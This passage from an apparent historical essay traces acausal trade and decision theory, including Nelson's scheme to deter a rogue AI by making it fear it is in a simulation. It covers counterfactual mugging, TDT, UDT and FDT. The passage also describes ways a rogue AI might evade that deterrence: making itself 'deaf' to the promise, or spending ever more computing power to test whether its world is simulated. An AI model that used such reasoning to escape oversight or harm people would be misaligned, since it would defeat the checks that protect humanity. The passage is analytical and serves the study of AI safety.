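- Deaf: P<sub>b</sub> × P<sub>n</sub> + 0 × (1 − P<sub>n</sub>) = P<sub>b</sub> × P<sub>n</sub>
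- Not deaf: P<sub>g</sub>

The AI should therefore make itself deaf if P<sub>b</sub> × P<sub>n</sub> > P<sub>g</sub>. If P<sub>b</sub> is 0.99 and P<sub>g</sub> is 0.90, this holds when P<sub>n</sub> is above 0.909, so the promise works only if the AI gives more than about 9% to being in a simulation. In general, its credence must be above 1 − P<sub>g</sub>/P<sub>b</sub>, which is the share of its prospects that it loses by sparing the Earth:

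| Chance of success if it seizes the Earth | Chance of success if it spares the Earth | Credence in a simulation above which it spares people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 49.5% |

The first row uses Nelson's rewards as probabilities, and the other figures are only illustrations. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

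An AI that does understand the promise can use the same inequality to decide whether to defy it. Deafness therefore gains the AI nothing extra if people treat deaf and defiant AIs alike. It helps only if people would give up on an AI they couldn't influence. The original objection included the reply that people might intend to keep their word whatever the AI did to itself, and that an AI that foresaw this might decide to keep listening. Each side would then want to commit first, and the inequality can't settle which succeeds, because it takes the AI's credence as given. Another reader replied that the objection requires every AI to ignore threats from everybody, even from agents it considers irrational, and also requires the simulation to count as a threat. If the simulation is an offer instead, an AI that ignores it may be losing a good bargain.

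### Which AIs the promise could reach

One LessWrong reader raised three more objections. The first was that nobody could promise to simulate every possible rogue AI. One might want large Mersenne primes, another the digits of pi, and a third some obscure constant. Another reader replied that people need only simulate a random sample of the AIs that somebody might have built. The objector answered that there were so many possibilities that each AI should still think it very unlikely that anyone had picked it.

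This overlooks how unlikely it also was that anyone would build that particular AI. Suppose there are a million equally likely rogue AIs, humanity had a 10% chance of success, and a successful humanity would simulate one of the million at random. The prior probability that an AI wanting the digits of pi would be built for real was 90% of a millionth, and the probability that it would be simulated was 10% of a millionth. The million cancels out, so the AI should assign a 10% probability to being the copy, just above the 9.1% in the example. The real difficulty is that people would have to sample from roughly the right distribution. The promise would not deter an AI of a kind they thought too improbable to include.

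The second objection concerned an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible and doesn't count simulated ones. If it is in a simulation, nothing it does is likely to affect the number of real paperclips, so it may as well act as though it were in the real world and destroy humanity. The reply conceded this and limited the proposal to AIs that could be satisfied by something finite, such as a calculation with a last digit. A calculation also still counts when it is done inside a simulation, because real hardware carries out the steps. A friendly AI could instead reward the rogue AI by making real paperclips outside the simulation, but this would work only if the rogue AI cared about paperclips in a world it will never see. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) adds that people may be unable to offer an AI enough if it values every share of the cosmos equally and even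 a small favour requires a substantial minimum sacrifice or risk.

The third objection was that a faithful simulation might take too much computing power. One reader replied that a simulation can be cruder than reality, because the minds inside it have never seen reality and don't know how much detail to expect. If the AI realized that its world was fake, the simulators could even delete that realization from its memory. The objector thought that an AI able to improve itself might still notice small discrepancies, and that tampering with its memory would be much harder than simulating the physics. Nelson reported under *Things that could go wrong* (2007) that the writer gwern had suggested a test by email, in which the AI would deliberately use more and more computing power to see whether its universe ran short.

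That post is mainly a list of Nelson's own doubts. The AI might destroy the world before it considers whether the world is real. Its builders, who are sure that they are not in a simulation, might program the same certainty into it. It might also make many simulated copies of itself, as Dr. Evil could have done with his brains in vats. Nelson still thought the chance of success was large enough that the attempt might be worthwhile. In his 2012 list he added that the bounded version of AIXI, the agent in his draft, can't reason constructively about computers as powerful as itself, so it would have difficulty conceiving of the friendly AI that was supposed to be simulating it. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, considers Nelson's proposal the most explicit early attempt to influence a future AI by leaving it a message, but notes that the AI may doubt that a friendly AI will ever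 exist or be able to model it.

The arithmetic shows that the incentive is coherent, since an AI with suitable goals and enough doubt that its surroundings are real would do better by sparing people. But a thought experiment can't show that the incentive would influence an AI that someone built, because that depends on the AI's goals and how it forms beliefs, which Nelson could only assume.

### Why either side would keep the bargain

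Hofstadter's players all wanted money and existed at the same time. In Nelson's thought experiment, the rogue AI's goal is to carry out a calculation, while people want to live, and each side wins in a possible history where the other has lost. His proposal therefore gave later writers a trading partner with different values in a possible world that did not come about, but it lacked a decision theory that would lead both partners to keep their side of the bargain.

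The original version doesn't require the AI to follow a new decision theory. An AI that can't tell whether it is the copy has an ordinary causal reason to behave, because if it is the copy, attacking will get it switched off. An AI that knows it is real has no such reason, because sparing people has no effect on a world in which the friendly AI won. Evidential decision theory doesn't help much either. An AI that is certain the friendly AI lost can't treat its own mercy as evidence of a reward, unless it believes that the other branch of history also exists.

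People would face a similar problem in 2050. They would be safe, no rogue AI would have appeared, and running the copy would use resources without making them any safer. To keep the promise small, Nelson's blog post *The Open Promise* limited any such commitment to about 0.00001 of humanity's resources after its success, and excluded anything that people would then consider blatantly unethical. In return, the promise had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, for example by cutting a 50% risk of destruction to just under 49.9995%. A small promise is easier to keep, but people who are already safe still need a reason to keep it. Nelson acknowledges this "credibility gap" in his 2012 list and warns that they might lose interest or do the least that a vague promise allowed.

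In the AIXI draft, Nelson briefly wondered whether Alice could skip the detailed instructions and have her friendly AI use superrationality to maximize its own prior probability of existing. The 2012 list includes a similar possibility, that a friendly AI with an unusual decision theory might spend resources on deterrence automatically, even if people no longer wanted it to. In that case, nobody would have needed to promise anything in 2007.

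## Decision theories proposed on LessWrong in 2009 and 2010

Nelson's proposal left people in 2050 with a promise but no further reason to keep it. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle on LessWrong that presents this difficulty in a simpler form, using a coin toss and $100. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, already had an unpublished decision theory that solved Newcomb's problem to his satisfaction, but it didn't solve Nesov's puzzle. In August, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory that solved it. With only a small extension, Dai's theory recommends trade with somebody in another possible world.

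### The counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined that Omega, which never lies and can predict your decisions, has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else.

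Before the toss, a policy of paying is clearly better than a policy of refusing:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

After the toss, you know that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses you $100. If you had heard about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss. Everyone who pays Omega knows in advance that they will leave $100 poorer, whereas someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem leaves with a million dollars.

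The coin might land heads in another Everett branch, where another version of you really would collect the $10,000. Nesov therefore also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches, so that the payment happens only in a merely possible world.

Neither of the older theories recommends paying, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Your payment can't cause anything in the heads case. It isn't good news about the heads case either, because you already know the coin landed tails. The puzzle may be slightly older than Nesov's post. A commenter pointed out that, according to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, someone named Korff had come up with much the same puzzle.

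### Timeless decision theory

In July 2009, Yudkowsky included a version of the mugging in a list of problems he couldn't solve. He thought you should obviously pay, because an agent that expected such offers and could rewrite its own code would make itself pay. But his timeless decision theory (TDT) didn't give that answer. Readers complained about having to discuss a theory they couldn't read, and in August he posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A long paper followed the next year.

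The theory starts from an example in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), in which two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked it out, so you give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen. If the screens were independent, there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia's shows the first number and Neptune's the second. But you expect both screens to show the same number, even though no signal passes between the calculators and you have already taken into account everything physical that they have in common.

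A causal graph represents variables as nodes and the influences between them as arrows. Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both screens. He used this node to represent your uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, not a physical cause.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats an agent's decision as the result of a computation that any copy or faithful simulation of the agent also carries out. The agent considers each possible value of the node for that result in a causal graph, works out what else would change, and picks the value with the best expected outcome. In Yudkowsky's summary, you should "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

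He described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player, Andy, is a person who runs as software. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. A causal decision theorist imagines changing the 8 a.m. choice while the copy's choice stays the same, which means imagining that one computation gives two different results. Under TDT, Andy sets the node that represents the output of both runs. If he sets it to "one box", the copy also takes one box, and the million is in it.

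The predictor doesn't need an exact copy. Yudkowsky recalled the story of Gauss, who as a schoolboy saw that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. A predictor could also take shortcuts, such as ignoring the colour of Andy's walls if it made no difference to his decision. For a predictor that is usually but not always right, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, though he considered this solution somewhat ad hoc.

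Twins in a prisoner's dilemma also share a node. If civilizations A and B ran the same computation, each would get 2 if its output were "give" and 1 if it were "keep", so both would give. Yudkowsky presented this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

TDT also avoids the evidential reasoner's mistake about smoking. In Yudkowsky's version of that problem, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. With the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Under TDT, you should chew, because the result of your computation doesn't affect whether you have the gene. Leslie had made the same distinction when he argued that you can quasi-cause your twin's behaviour but not the gene behind it.

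An agent that follows TDT as Yudkowsky first stated it still refuses to pay Omega. Omega's prediction depends on the agent's computation, so deciding to pay makes it true that Omega would have rewarded the agent after heads. But the agent takes account of its observations before it compares its options. It has learned that the coin landed tails, so it gives no weight to what would have happened after heads and considers only the $100 it would lose. The LessWrong Wiki describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined, and notes Yudkowsky's argument for paying if the offer will recur, which would also persuade a causal decision theorist.

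### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, left out the step in which the agent discards the worlds that don't fit its observations. He treated the world as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm somewhere inside it. The algorithm receives an input, which contains all the agent's memories and sensations, and returns an output, which is the decision. The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so it keeps a list. Later writers called this updateless decision theory (UDT), and in its improved form the procedure is as follows:

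1. List the programs that may contain you, and give each a weight.
2. List your possible policies. A policy is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, so it specifies what you would do whatever you observed.
3. For each policy, work out how each program would run if you followed that policy, and how much you would value the result.
4. Multiply each value by the program's weight, add them up, and choose the policy with the highest total.
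5. Find your actual input in the mapping and do what it specifies.

The August 2009 version received an input and then looked for the best output for that input alone, though it still took every program on the list into account. In February 2010, Dai switched to choosing whole mappings from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions formally.

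To see why the change matters, suppose that two copies of you learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and that each wins $10 if one says "A" and the other says "B". Neither can tell which answer is good without knowing what the other will say. But both can adopt the single policy "number 1 says A and number 2 says B". The reverse policy would be just as good, but copies with the same code will break the tie in the same way.

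Dai ran his procedure on the mugging, with an AI that has $100 to begin with. Both outcomes of the toss have a weight of one half:

| Policy | Final balance after tails | Final balance after heads | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the AI pays. It knows that the coin landed tails, but uses this only to find the right entry in its policy. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. The payment is a hundredth of the prize, so paying is worthwhile if deciding to pay raises the probability that Omega predicted payment by more than one percentage point. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts the idea more boldly: "You're all your copies at once."

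An updateless agent still learns from evidence. Dai gave the example of an AI that earns points for accurately predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn, which starts with five red and five white. The best policy is to set the probability that the next ball is red to the proportion of red among those remaining, such as 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same probabilities, but the updateless AI finds them by working out which policy scores best over all the orders in which the balls could appear.

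Dai suggested that the list of programs should by default cover every mathematical structure. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that all such structures physically exist, and Dai thought nobody could rule out that they do, or that we care about them even if they don't. An agent with such a list has preferences about what happens in worlds it knows it isn't in.

### From a mugger to a trading partner

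Omega rewards people who would pay because the puzzle stipulates that it does. To turn the mugging into a trade, replace Omega with another agent that has a motive of its own. Suppose there are two equally weighted possible histories. A controls the resources in one and B controls them in the other, and each can give up 1 unit of value to produce 2 for the other. Both are updateless, so each judges its policy by the results in both histories:

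- Both give: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 for each
- Both keep: 0 for each
- Only A gives: −0.5 for A and 1 for B

This is a prisoner's dilemma again, except that the players live in different possible worlds. As in the original exchange, A should give if doing so raises the probability that B gives by more than one half. But the decision now also depends on the weight A assigns to B's history. Even if B is sure to match A's choice, A should give only if that weight is above one third.

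Nelson's proposal lacked this kind of reason. An updateless rogue AI could be certain it was not in a simulation and still spare people, because it would also weigh what its policy leads to in the history where people won. People who had won could run its calculation for the same reason. Under TDT as first stated, neither side would have a reason to help the other once it knew who had won.

But the trade works only if B's policy depends on A's, and Dai's theory is little help in working out whether it does. The theory leaves that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for whatever part of the agent estimates how its choice affects other computations. Yudkowsky had acknowledged a similar gap in July. TDT could handle an agent whose behaviour depended simply on what you chose, as Omega's does, or one in a perfectly symmetrical position. But if each agent's choice depends on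 how the other's choice depends on its own, the reasoning never ends, and he had no general way to stop it. The next attempts used programs that search for proofs about each other.

### Paying after the reason has lapsed

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* answered many people's first objection to paying Omega, which is that the coin has already landed tails and paying can no longer win them the $10,000. The commenter asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega would then tell you that you would have received $10,000 if you were someone who pays after tails, and you would wish you were. The commenter argued that if you want to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails.

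A causal decision theorist can reasonably wish to have been a payer and still deny that paying is rational, as with taking one box. An agent that can change its own code could also keep the $100 today and resolve to pay next time, which would secure the benefit of every future offer. The case for paying the first time depends on judging the act from the agent's earlier position, before it knew how the coin had landed.

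Academic philosophers were arguing about a similar question at the time. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that it isn't a fault in standard decision theory if it leads people to disaster only because they can't bind themselves in advance. Meacham (2009) argued in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and should probably be rejected. If he is right, Nesov's victim can't justify refusing on the grounds that there was no chance to sign a contract. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) later identified the underlying assumption as the idea that the present is special, so agents must privilege the moment of decision.

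Another possibility is that the disagreement is about values. Some LessWrong readers argued that an agent could consistently care only about the actual world, and that such an agent should refuse. If they are right, UDT shows what to do if you also care about what would have happened, but not that refusing is irrational. Likewise, trade with possible worlds can't benefit an agent that cares only about the actual one.

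A different objection appeals to Omega's opposite. Suppose "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. A policy of paying then loses money whenever you meet No-mega. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability of meeting Omega. Paying is the better policy if $4,950 × (1 − *p*) is more than $10,000 × *p*, which means that *p* must be below about 33%. (The commenter who first did this calculation got 9/29, or 31%, by counting the $100 as a tenth of the prize.)

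Defenders replied that the puzzle specifies Omega, and that No-mega is still as unlikely after Omega appears as it was before. An updateless agent can't fully rely on that reply, because it is supposed to choose its policy by the weights it had before anyone appeared. A better reply is that for every No-mega watching unseen, there could equally be an agent that rewards people for paying, so the two roughly cancel out and only Omega's offer remains. In acausal trade nobody announces an offer, so an agent must estimate from its prior weights alone which policies others are more likely to reward.

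Commenters also proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed the other way, but now asks you to murder fifteen people. Some said they would do it. Another reader replied that anyone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

### What would happen if a program did otherwise

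TDT and UDT both require an agent to ask what would happen if its computation had a different result. But a fixed computation has only one result, so any other result is logically impossible. For example, there is no obvious way to say what the world would be like if 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186, because it isn't clear which other facts of arithmetic should change too.

Yudkowsky accepted that nearly all the confusion about such problems lies here. He replied that an agent doesn't know the result of its own computation until it has finished deciding, so it never imagines anything it knows to be impossible. A causal decision theorist does when he imagines that he and his exact copy choose differently. Yudkowsky also argued that nobody can test claims about choices people don't make, and that we may as well imagine those choices in the way that makes us richer. This won't persuade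 anyone who thinks the predictor simply rewards irrationality.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that causal decision theorists can mispredict the results of their own choices. Suppose the opaque box has been full in 63 of 100 earlier games. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the prediction may conclude that it has a 63% chance of getting the million if it takes both boxes. If it is also offered a third option, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full, it expects to gain $215 from the bet. But a predictor that foresees this choice will have left the box empty, so the agent loses its $100. A causal decision theorist can avoid this loss by working out in advance what he will choose, and Yudkowsky's point was that he needs to do so.

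It is also unclear which computations count as the same. In Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction depends on the agent's algorithm because Dai wrote it that way. One LessWrong reader objected that UDT should work out what depends on the agent's decision, and that the program assumes the answer instead. Another defended the program as merely a restatement of the puzzle. That defence is fair for puzzles, where the author decides how Omega works. But nobody has written down the program that contains a distant civilization, so we don't know whether that civilization's reasoning depends on ours in the required way.

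### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which continued this work. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that neither of two standard formulations of decision theory describes an ideal procedure for an AI to approximate. They recommended further research on choosing whole policies and on "logical counterfactuals", which are suppositions about what would follow if a computation had a different result. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

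The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He discussed the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, so he considered it the rational choice, even though nearly everyone who makes it leaves with only $1,000. He thought FDT depends on the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, and he saw no reason to accept that idea. He also objected to reasoning from suppositions about what FDT might have recommended, because its recommendation in a given problem is fixed and supposing a different one means supposing something impossible.

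The first of these complaints repeats Lewis's reply to the taunt that one-boxers end up richer, so people who rejected that reply will reject this complaint too. The second is harder to dismiss, because the theory's advice depends on the answers to such questions and nobody has a general method for finding them.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is also not clearly better for the agent that follows it. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. Two AIs that follow TDT are in a pool with a third AI that you submit, and none of them knows which opponent it will face. If yours follows causal decision theory, each TDT agent is equally likely to face it or the other TDT agent. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to a TDT agent and defecting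 is worth 1, so it cooperates. Your AI defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT agent in its place would have got 5.

Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which others respond to what you decide, not to how your decision depends on theirs. The TDT agents might also defect against everybody if you submitted a causal AI, to discourage you from doing so. This raises the question of who commits first, which he listed as unsolved. The same question had come up in discussion of Nelson's deaf AI. In the same reply, Yudkowsky remarked that AI designers in distant parts of reality might be discussing the issue using the same logic. People deciding whether to build such an AI might therefore already belong to a large group whose choices are correlated.

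In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought MIRI had perhaps been wrong to promote FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented it as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. His list of unsolved problems includes the success of the causal AI in the mixed pool, the race to commit first, and how to define logical counterfactuals.

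A decision theory specifies what an ideal agent would do under its rules. It isn't evidence that any person or machine follows them. Yudkowsky mentioned brief experiments in an online chatroom in which most people's choices fitted TDT better than the older theories, but his summary gives no figures. Dai's list also includes a difficulty in applying UDT to people. The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which makes its correlation with other agents a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans can't inspect themselves this way, and Dai knew of no account of how they should estimate those correlations instead.

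## Comment threads in which possible worlds begin to trade, 2009 to 2012

Before Wei Dai published his updateless theory in August 2009, he and Nesov had discussed trade between possible worlds in the comments on one of his posts. They returned to the subject a year later with the researcher Carl Shulman, in a LessWrong thread open to any topic. In 2012 another reader asked whether such trade would leave every AI with the same goals. These comments are good evidence of when somebody had an idea, but only a handful of people wrote them, so they tell us little about what LessWrong readers in general believed.

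### A puzzle about two rooms

Wei Dai posted *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* on 7 June 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The axiom of independence is one of the assumptions behind the usual way of ranking choices by their expected utility. Suppose one gamble gives you A with probability *p* and otherwise C, while another gives you B with probability *p* and otherwise C. According to the axiom, you should prefer the first gamble if and only if you prefer A to B. C happens in a different possible world, so it shouldn't affect your preference between A and B in this one.

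Dai thought the axiom made no sense when you are uncertain about where you are rather than what the world is like. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. Whether you prefer vaccine A for yourself therefore depends on which vaccine the person in the other room gets, so you can't value what happens in each room separately.

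Nesov replied that the problem arises with any kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". If an agent in one world acts for the sake of what another agent does in a different world, the worlds are no more separate than the two rooms. He considered independence an approximation, "adequate for our low-intelligence times", that would stop holding once minds could study other possible worlds in enough detail.

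One reader denied that possible worlds could trade. The reader argued that in the usual model, each possible future has its own probability and value, and anyone who thinks two of them interact has described them wrongly. The reader also rejected Nesov's counterfactual mugging, writing, "You can't gain money in another branch by giving up the $100."

Someone, probably Nesov, answered with an example. History forks into two equally probable worlds, with agent A developing in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce either some of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values. Judged from before the fork, both do better if each produces what the other values. The commenter called this "counterfactual trade" and argued that anyone who would pay in the mugging should accept it too.

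The sceptic pointed out that this was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, "only distributed across possible worlds", and that nobody had explained what would make the two agents cooperate. The criticism was fair, and Dai's August theory didn't fully answer it.

Another reader objected that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world where B doesn't exist. Someone replied that people care about worlds they are absent from, since hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if it meant that everybody else would be tortured forever after the recipient's death. The reader then withdrew the objection.

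The idea was still informal. When a reader asked Nesov for a mathematical formulation that would show a nontrivial use for his theory, he replied that it was work in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly.

### One set of preferences for every world

Dai thought trade between possible worlds had "fairly radical implications". He started with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. If both adopt a common set of preferences, they are in effect cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky had argued that such agents ought to cooperate. Dai then supposed that one of the agents was in another possible world. If each can work out that the other might have existed, the same reasoning applies, and each should adopt the common preferences, expecting the other to do the same. He asked whether all sufficiently intelligent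 and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should therefore make one global trade and adopt a single compromise between all their preferences. He had started two threads on similar subjects, "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers", on the SL4 mailing list the year before.

Nesov said yes, but he didn't think the agents would have to change what they wanted. He wrote that "merging is just a way of looking at the system". You can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two (by treating a pair of them as one) or as one, and the system behaves the same way under each description.

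He also proposed a test for such a trade, which was that its terms should improve on anything a smaller group of the agents could arrange among themselves. Dai recognized this as the "core", a concept from cooperative game theory, which he was just learning. (He posted an introduction to the subject on 16 July, so this exchange probably took place in the preceding weeks.) The core is the set of outcomes that no player or group of players can improve on by acting on their own. He gave the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. In the usual analysis both players defect, but in cooperative game theory they first make an agreement that they then have to carry out. A player who walks away can count on only 0, so mutual cooperation is in the core.

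This theory can describe the terms that agents in different worlds might accept, but it assumes that the agents will keep to them. Dai also asked whether the rule for reaching a compromise would have to be so obviously fair that everyone could agree to it without discussion. Later writers on acausal bargaining took up that question.

### The paperclip maximizer that restores humanity

Nesov then described an implication he had noticed "a few weeks back". In his example, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible wipes out humanity. It then improves its own decision-making and notices that people might have built a friendly AI instead, which could have spent some of its resources on paperclips. To be the kind of agent that deserves those paperclips, the AI sets aside part of its world for human values and restores humanity from whatever information survives. Nesov gave some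 of the credit to Nelson's deterrence proposal and wrote that he "really should make a post on this."

He also suggested weighting each set of preferences roughly in proportion to the probability that someone could have launched an AI with those preferences. Humanity would get a share because its efforts had given a friendly AI a real chance of existing. Human origins or admirable values would not add to that share, since "humans in themselves claim no power". Dai concluded that probability helps determine an agent's bargaining power in this scheme.

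A simple example shows how both sides could gain. Suppose there was a 10% chance that people would build a friendly AI and a 90% chance that they would build one that wants paperclips. Whichever AI exists controls its whole world. Each side values the square root of its share of a world, so a whole world is worth 1 and a hundredth of a world is worth 0.1. The paperclip AI cedes 1% of its world, and the friendly AI would have ceded 50%:

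- Human value without trade: 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- Human value with trade: 0.1 × √0.5 + 0.9 × √0.01 = 0.161
- Paperclip value without trade: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Paperclip value with trade: 0.9 × √0.99 + 0.1 × √0.5 = 0.966

Both gain, because each gives up resources in the world where it has plenty and receives some in the world where it would have had none. This doesn't work if each side's value is simply proportional to its share. The total is then always 1, so one side can gain only what the other loses, and this particular swap would leave people worse off. But only one side needs to have diminishing returns:

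| How each side values its share | Human value with trade | Paperclip value with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the square root | 0.161 | 0.966 |
| Both in proportion | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| People by the square root, the AI in proportion | 0.161 | 0.941 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no obvious reason to care less about the billionth than the first. The trade still raises the AI's expected value from 0.90 to 0.941.

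The example also shows why Dai expected a common set of preferences. This trade gives people 50% of one world and 1% of the other, a probability-weighted average of 5.9%. If each side's value is the square root of its share, both sides would do better by giving people 5.9% of each world. Human value would rise to √0.059 = 0.243 and paperclip value to √0.941 = 0.970. Any trade that gives people different shares in the two worlds can be improved in this way, so AIs that had found the best terms would divide their worlds identically, as if they were two copies of a single AI with mixed goals.

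There are many such divisions, however, because both sides prefer any common human share between 1% and 19% to no trade. Nesov's rule suggests 10%, which is worth 0.316 to people and 0.949 to the paperclip AI, but the arithmetic doesn't require that share.

### Whether human values would drown among all the others

One reader thought this sounded "fishy" because human morality is a very small part of a vast space of possible preferences. Human values are also extremely complicated, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses would give them very little weight. The reader saw no reason for a paperclip AI to consider them at all.

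Nesov answered that the weights depend on which AIs somebody might have built, not on how simple their goals are. Nearly all possible goals get almost no weight because nobody was ever likely to build an AI with them, whereas people were trying to build a friendly one.

In the next reply, a commenter asked how far back the AI should look. It could consider a moment when a friendly AI had a fair chance, or a time before humans evolved, when human values were just one possibility among an enormous number. Nesov replied that an AI would care about other preferences only insofar as agents that hold them would help it in return. He admitted that information about the distant past might be too sparse for an AI to work out what anyone would want, in which case most possibilities would remain "averaged out to nothing specific". A paperclip AI and a friendly AI from Earth could reason about each other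 in more detail, because they would share nearly all their history.

This is a reasonable answer to which partners an AI could understand, but the outcome still depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose that, before life began on Earth, the probability of a human-built friendly AI was one in ten million, and that human values therefore get a ten-millionth of every world. By the square-root measure, that is worth about 0.0003, or 3,000 times as much as a ten-millionth chance of a whole world. From that starting point, people gain a lot by joining the global trade. But if they already have a 10% chance of a whole world, joining would reduce their expected value from 0.10 to 0.0003. Dai's theory doesn't settle how much an agent's prior weights should reflect what its builders know.

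### Small shares of the universe

The next long discussion took place in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010). A reader called multifoliaterose doubted that the future had to contain either a friendly AI or a paperclip maximizer, and expected people to build something in between. Nesov replied that human values were too complex for an AI to acquire by accident, and that even a small difference between its preferences and ours could lead to losses on an astronomical scale.

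Shulman answered that how much we would lose depended on how much people would gain from more resources. If each additional galaxy matters less to us than the one before, a small slice of the universe might be enough. An AI might give us that slice while negotiating our surrender, or because we were useful as "acausal bargaining chips" with civilizations elsewhere. He asked whether the whole light cone was really a hundred times better than 1% of it, since it is only ten times better if value grows with the square root of resources.

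Another reader thought it might be a hundred times better after all, because a friendly AI that controlled more of our light cone would have more to trade with unfriendly AIs in other possible worlds. Even if returns diminish within one world, the value of what we get in different worlds adds up, weighted by probability. Some worlds might also have far more resources than ours, and whoever controls those resources might trade a small share of them for a large share of ours. In that case, most of what people eventually achieved might come from trade.

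Nesov took this to suggest that a friendly AI should treat the world it controls mainly as a resource to trade for as much of what people value as it can get, in whichever worlds can produce it with the fewest resources. He also thought superintelligences in other possible worlds would then be good news. Unlike powerful aliens in our own world, they couldn't take our atoms, so we could only benefit from their wealth. Will Newsome, another regular commenter, joked that the economist Robin Hanson would be pleased to learn that economics was the fundamental law of the entire ensemble of universes.

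### The first known use of "acausal trade"

Nesov still disagreed with Shulman about whether people could expect anything from an unfriendly AI. He argued that bargaining matters only to those who control something, and not "when your atoms are used for something else". He expected one AI to end up in control of everything.

Shulman gave two counterexamples. In the first, an AI with a 90% chance of winning a war against humanity might agree to split the light cone nine to one if both sides could quickly build agents to enforce the deal. The second was "acausal trade, a la Rolf Nelson's AI-deterrence scheme", which requires people or their allies to have control in only some of the possibilities that the AI considers. He added that the AI might treat us well because benevolent aliens could be modelling its algorithm and would respond favourably if it did. Nesov conceded that he had forgotten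 about this, but he was still unsure how well the argument worked because he hadn't developed a formal model.

Shulman's comments in this thread contain the earliest uses of "acausal trade" found so far. He first used it in a list of reasons why an AI might give our preferences some weight, between "bargaining with transparency" and "altruistic brain emulations". He didn't explain the term, so he probably expected Nesov to understand it, and somebody may well have used it before. Its parts were already familiar, since Drescher had used the phrase "acausal self-interest" and commenters in the 2009 thread had written about trade between possible worlds and "counterfactual trade".

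The new term also covered more than "counterfactual trade" did, because Shulman's benevolent aliens, unlike the friendly AI that nobody built, might really exist.

### Extinction, an unfriendly AI and a friendly AI

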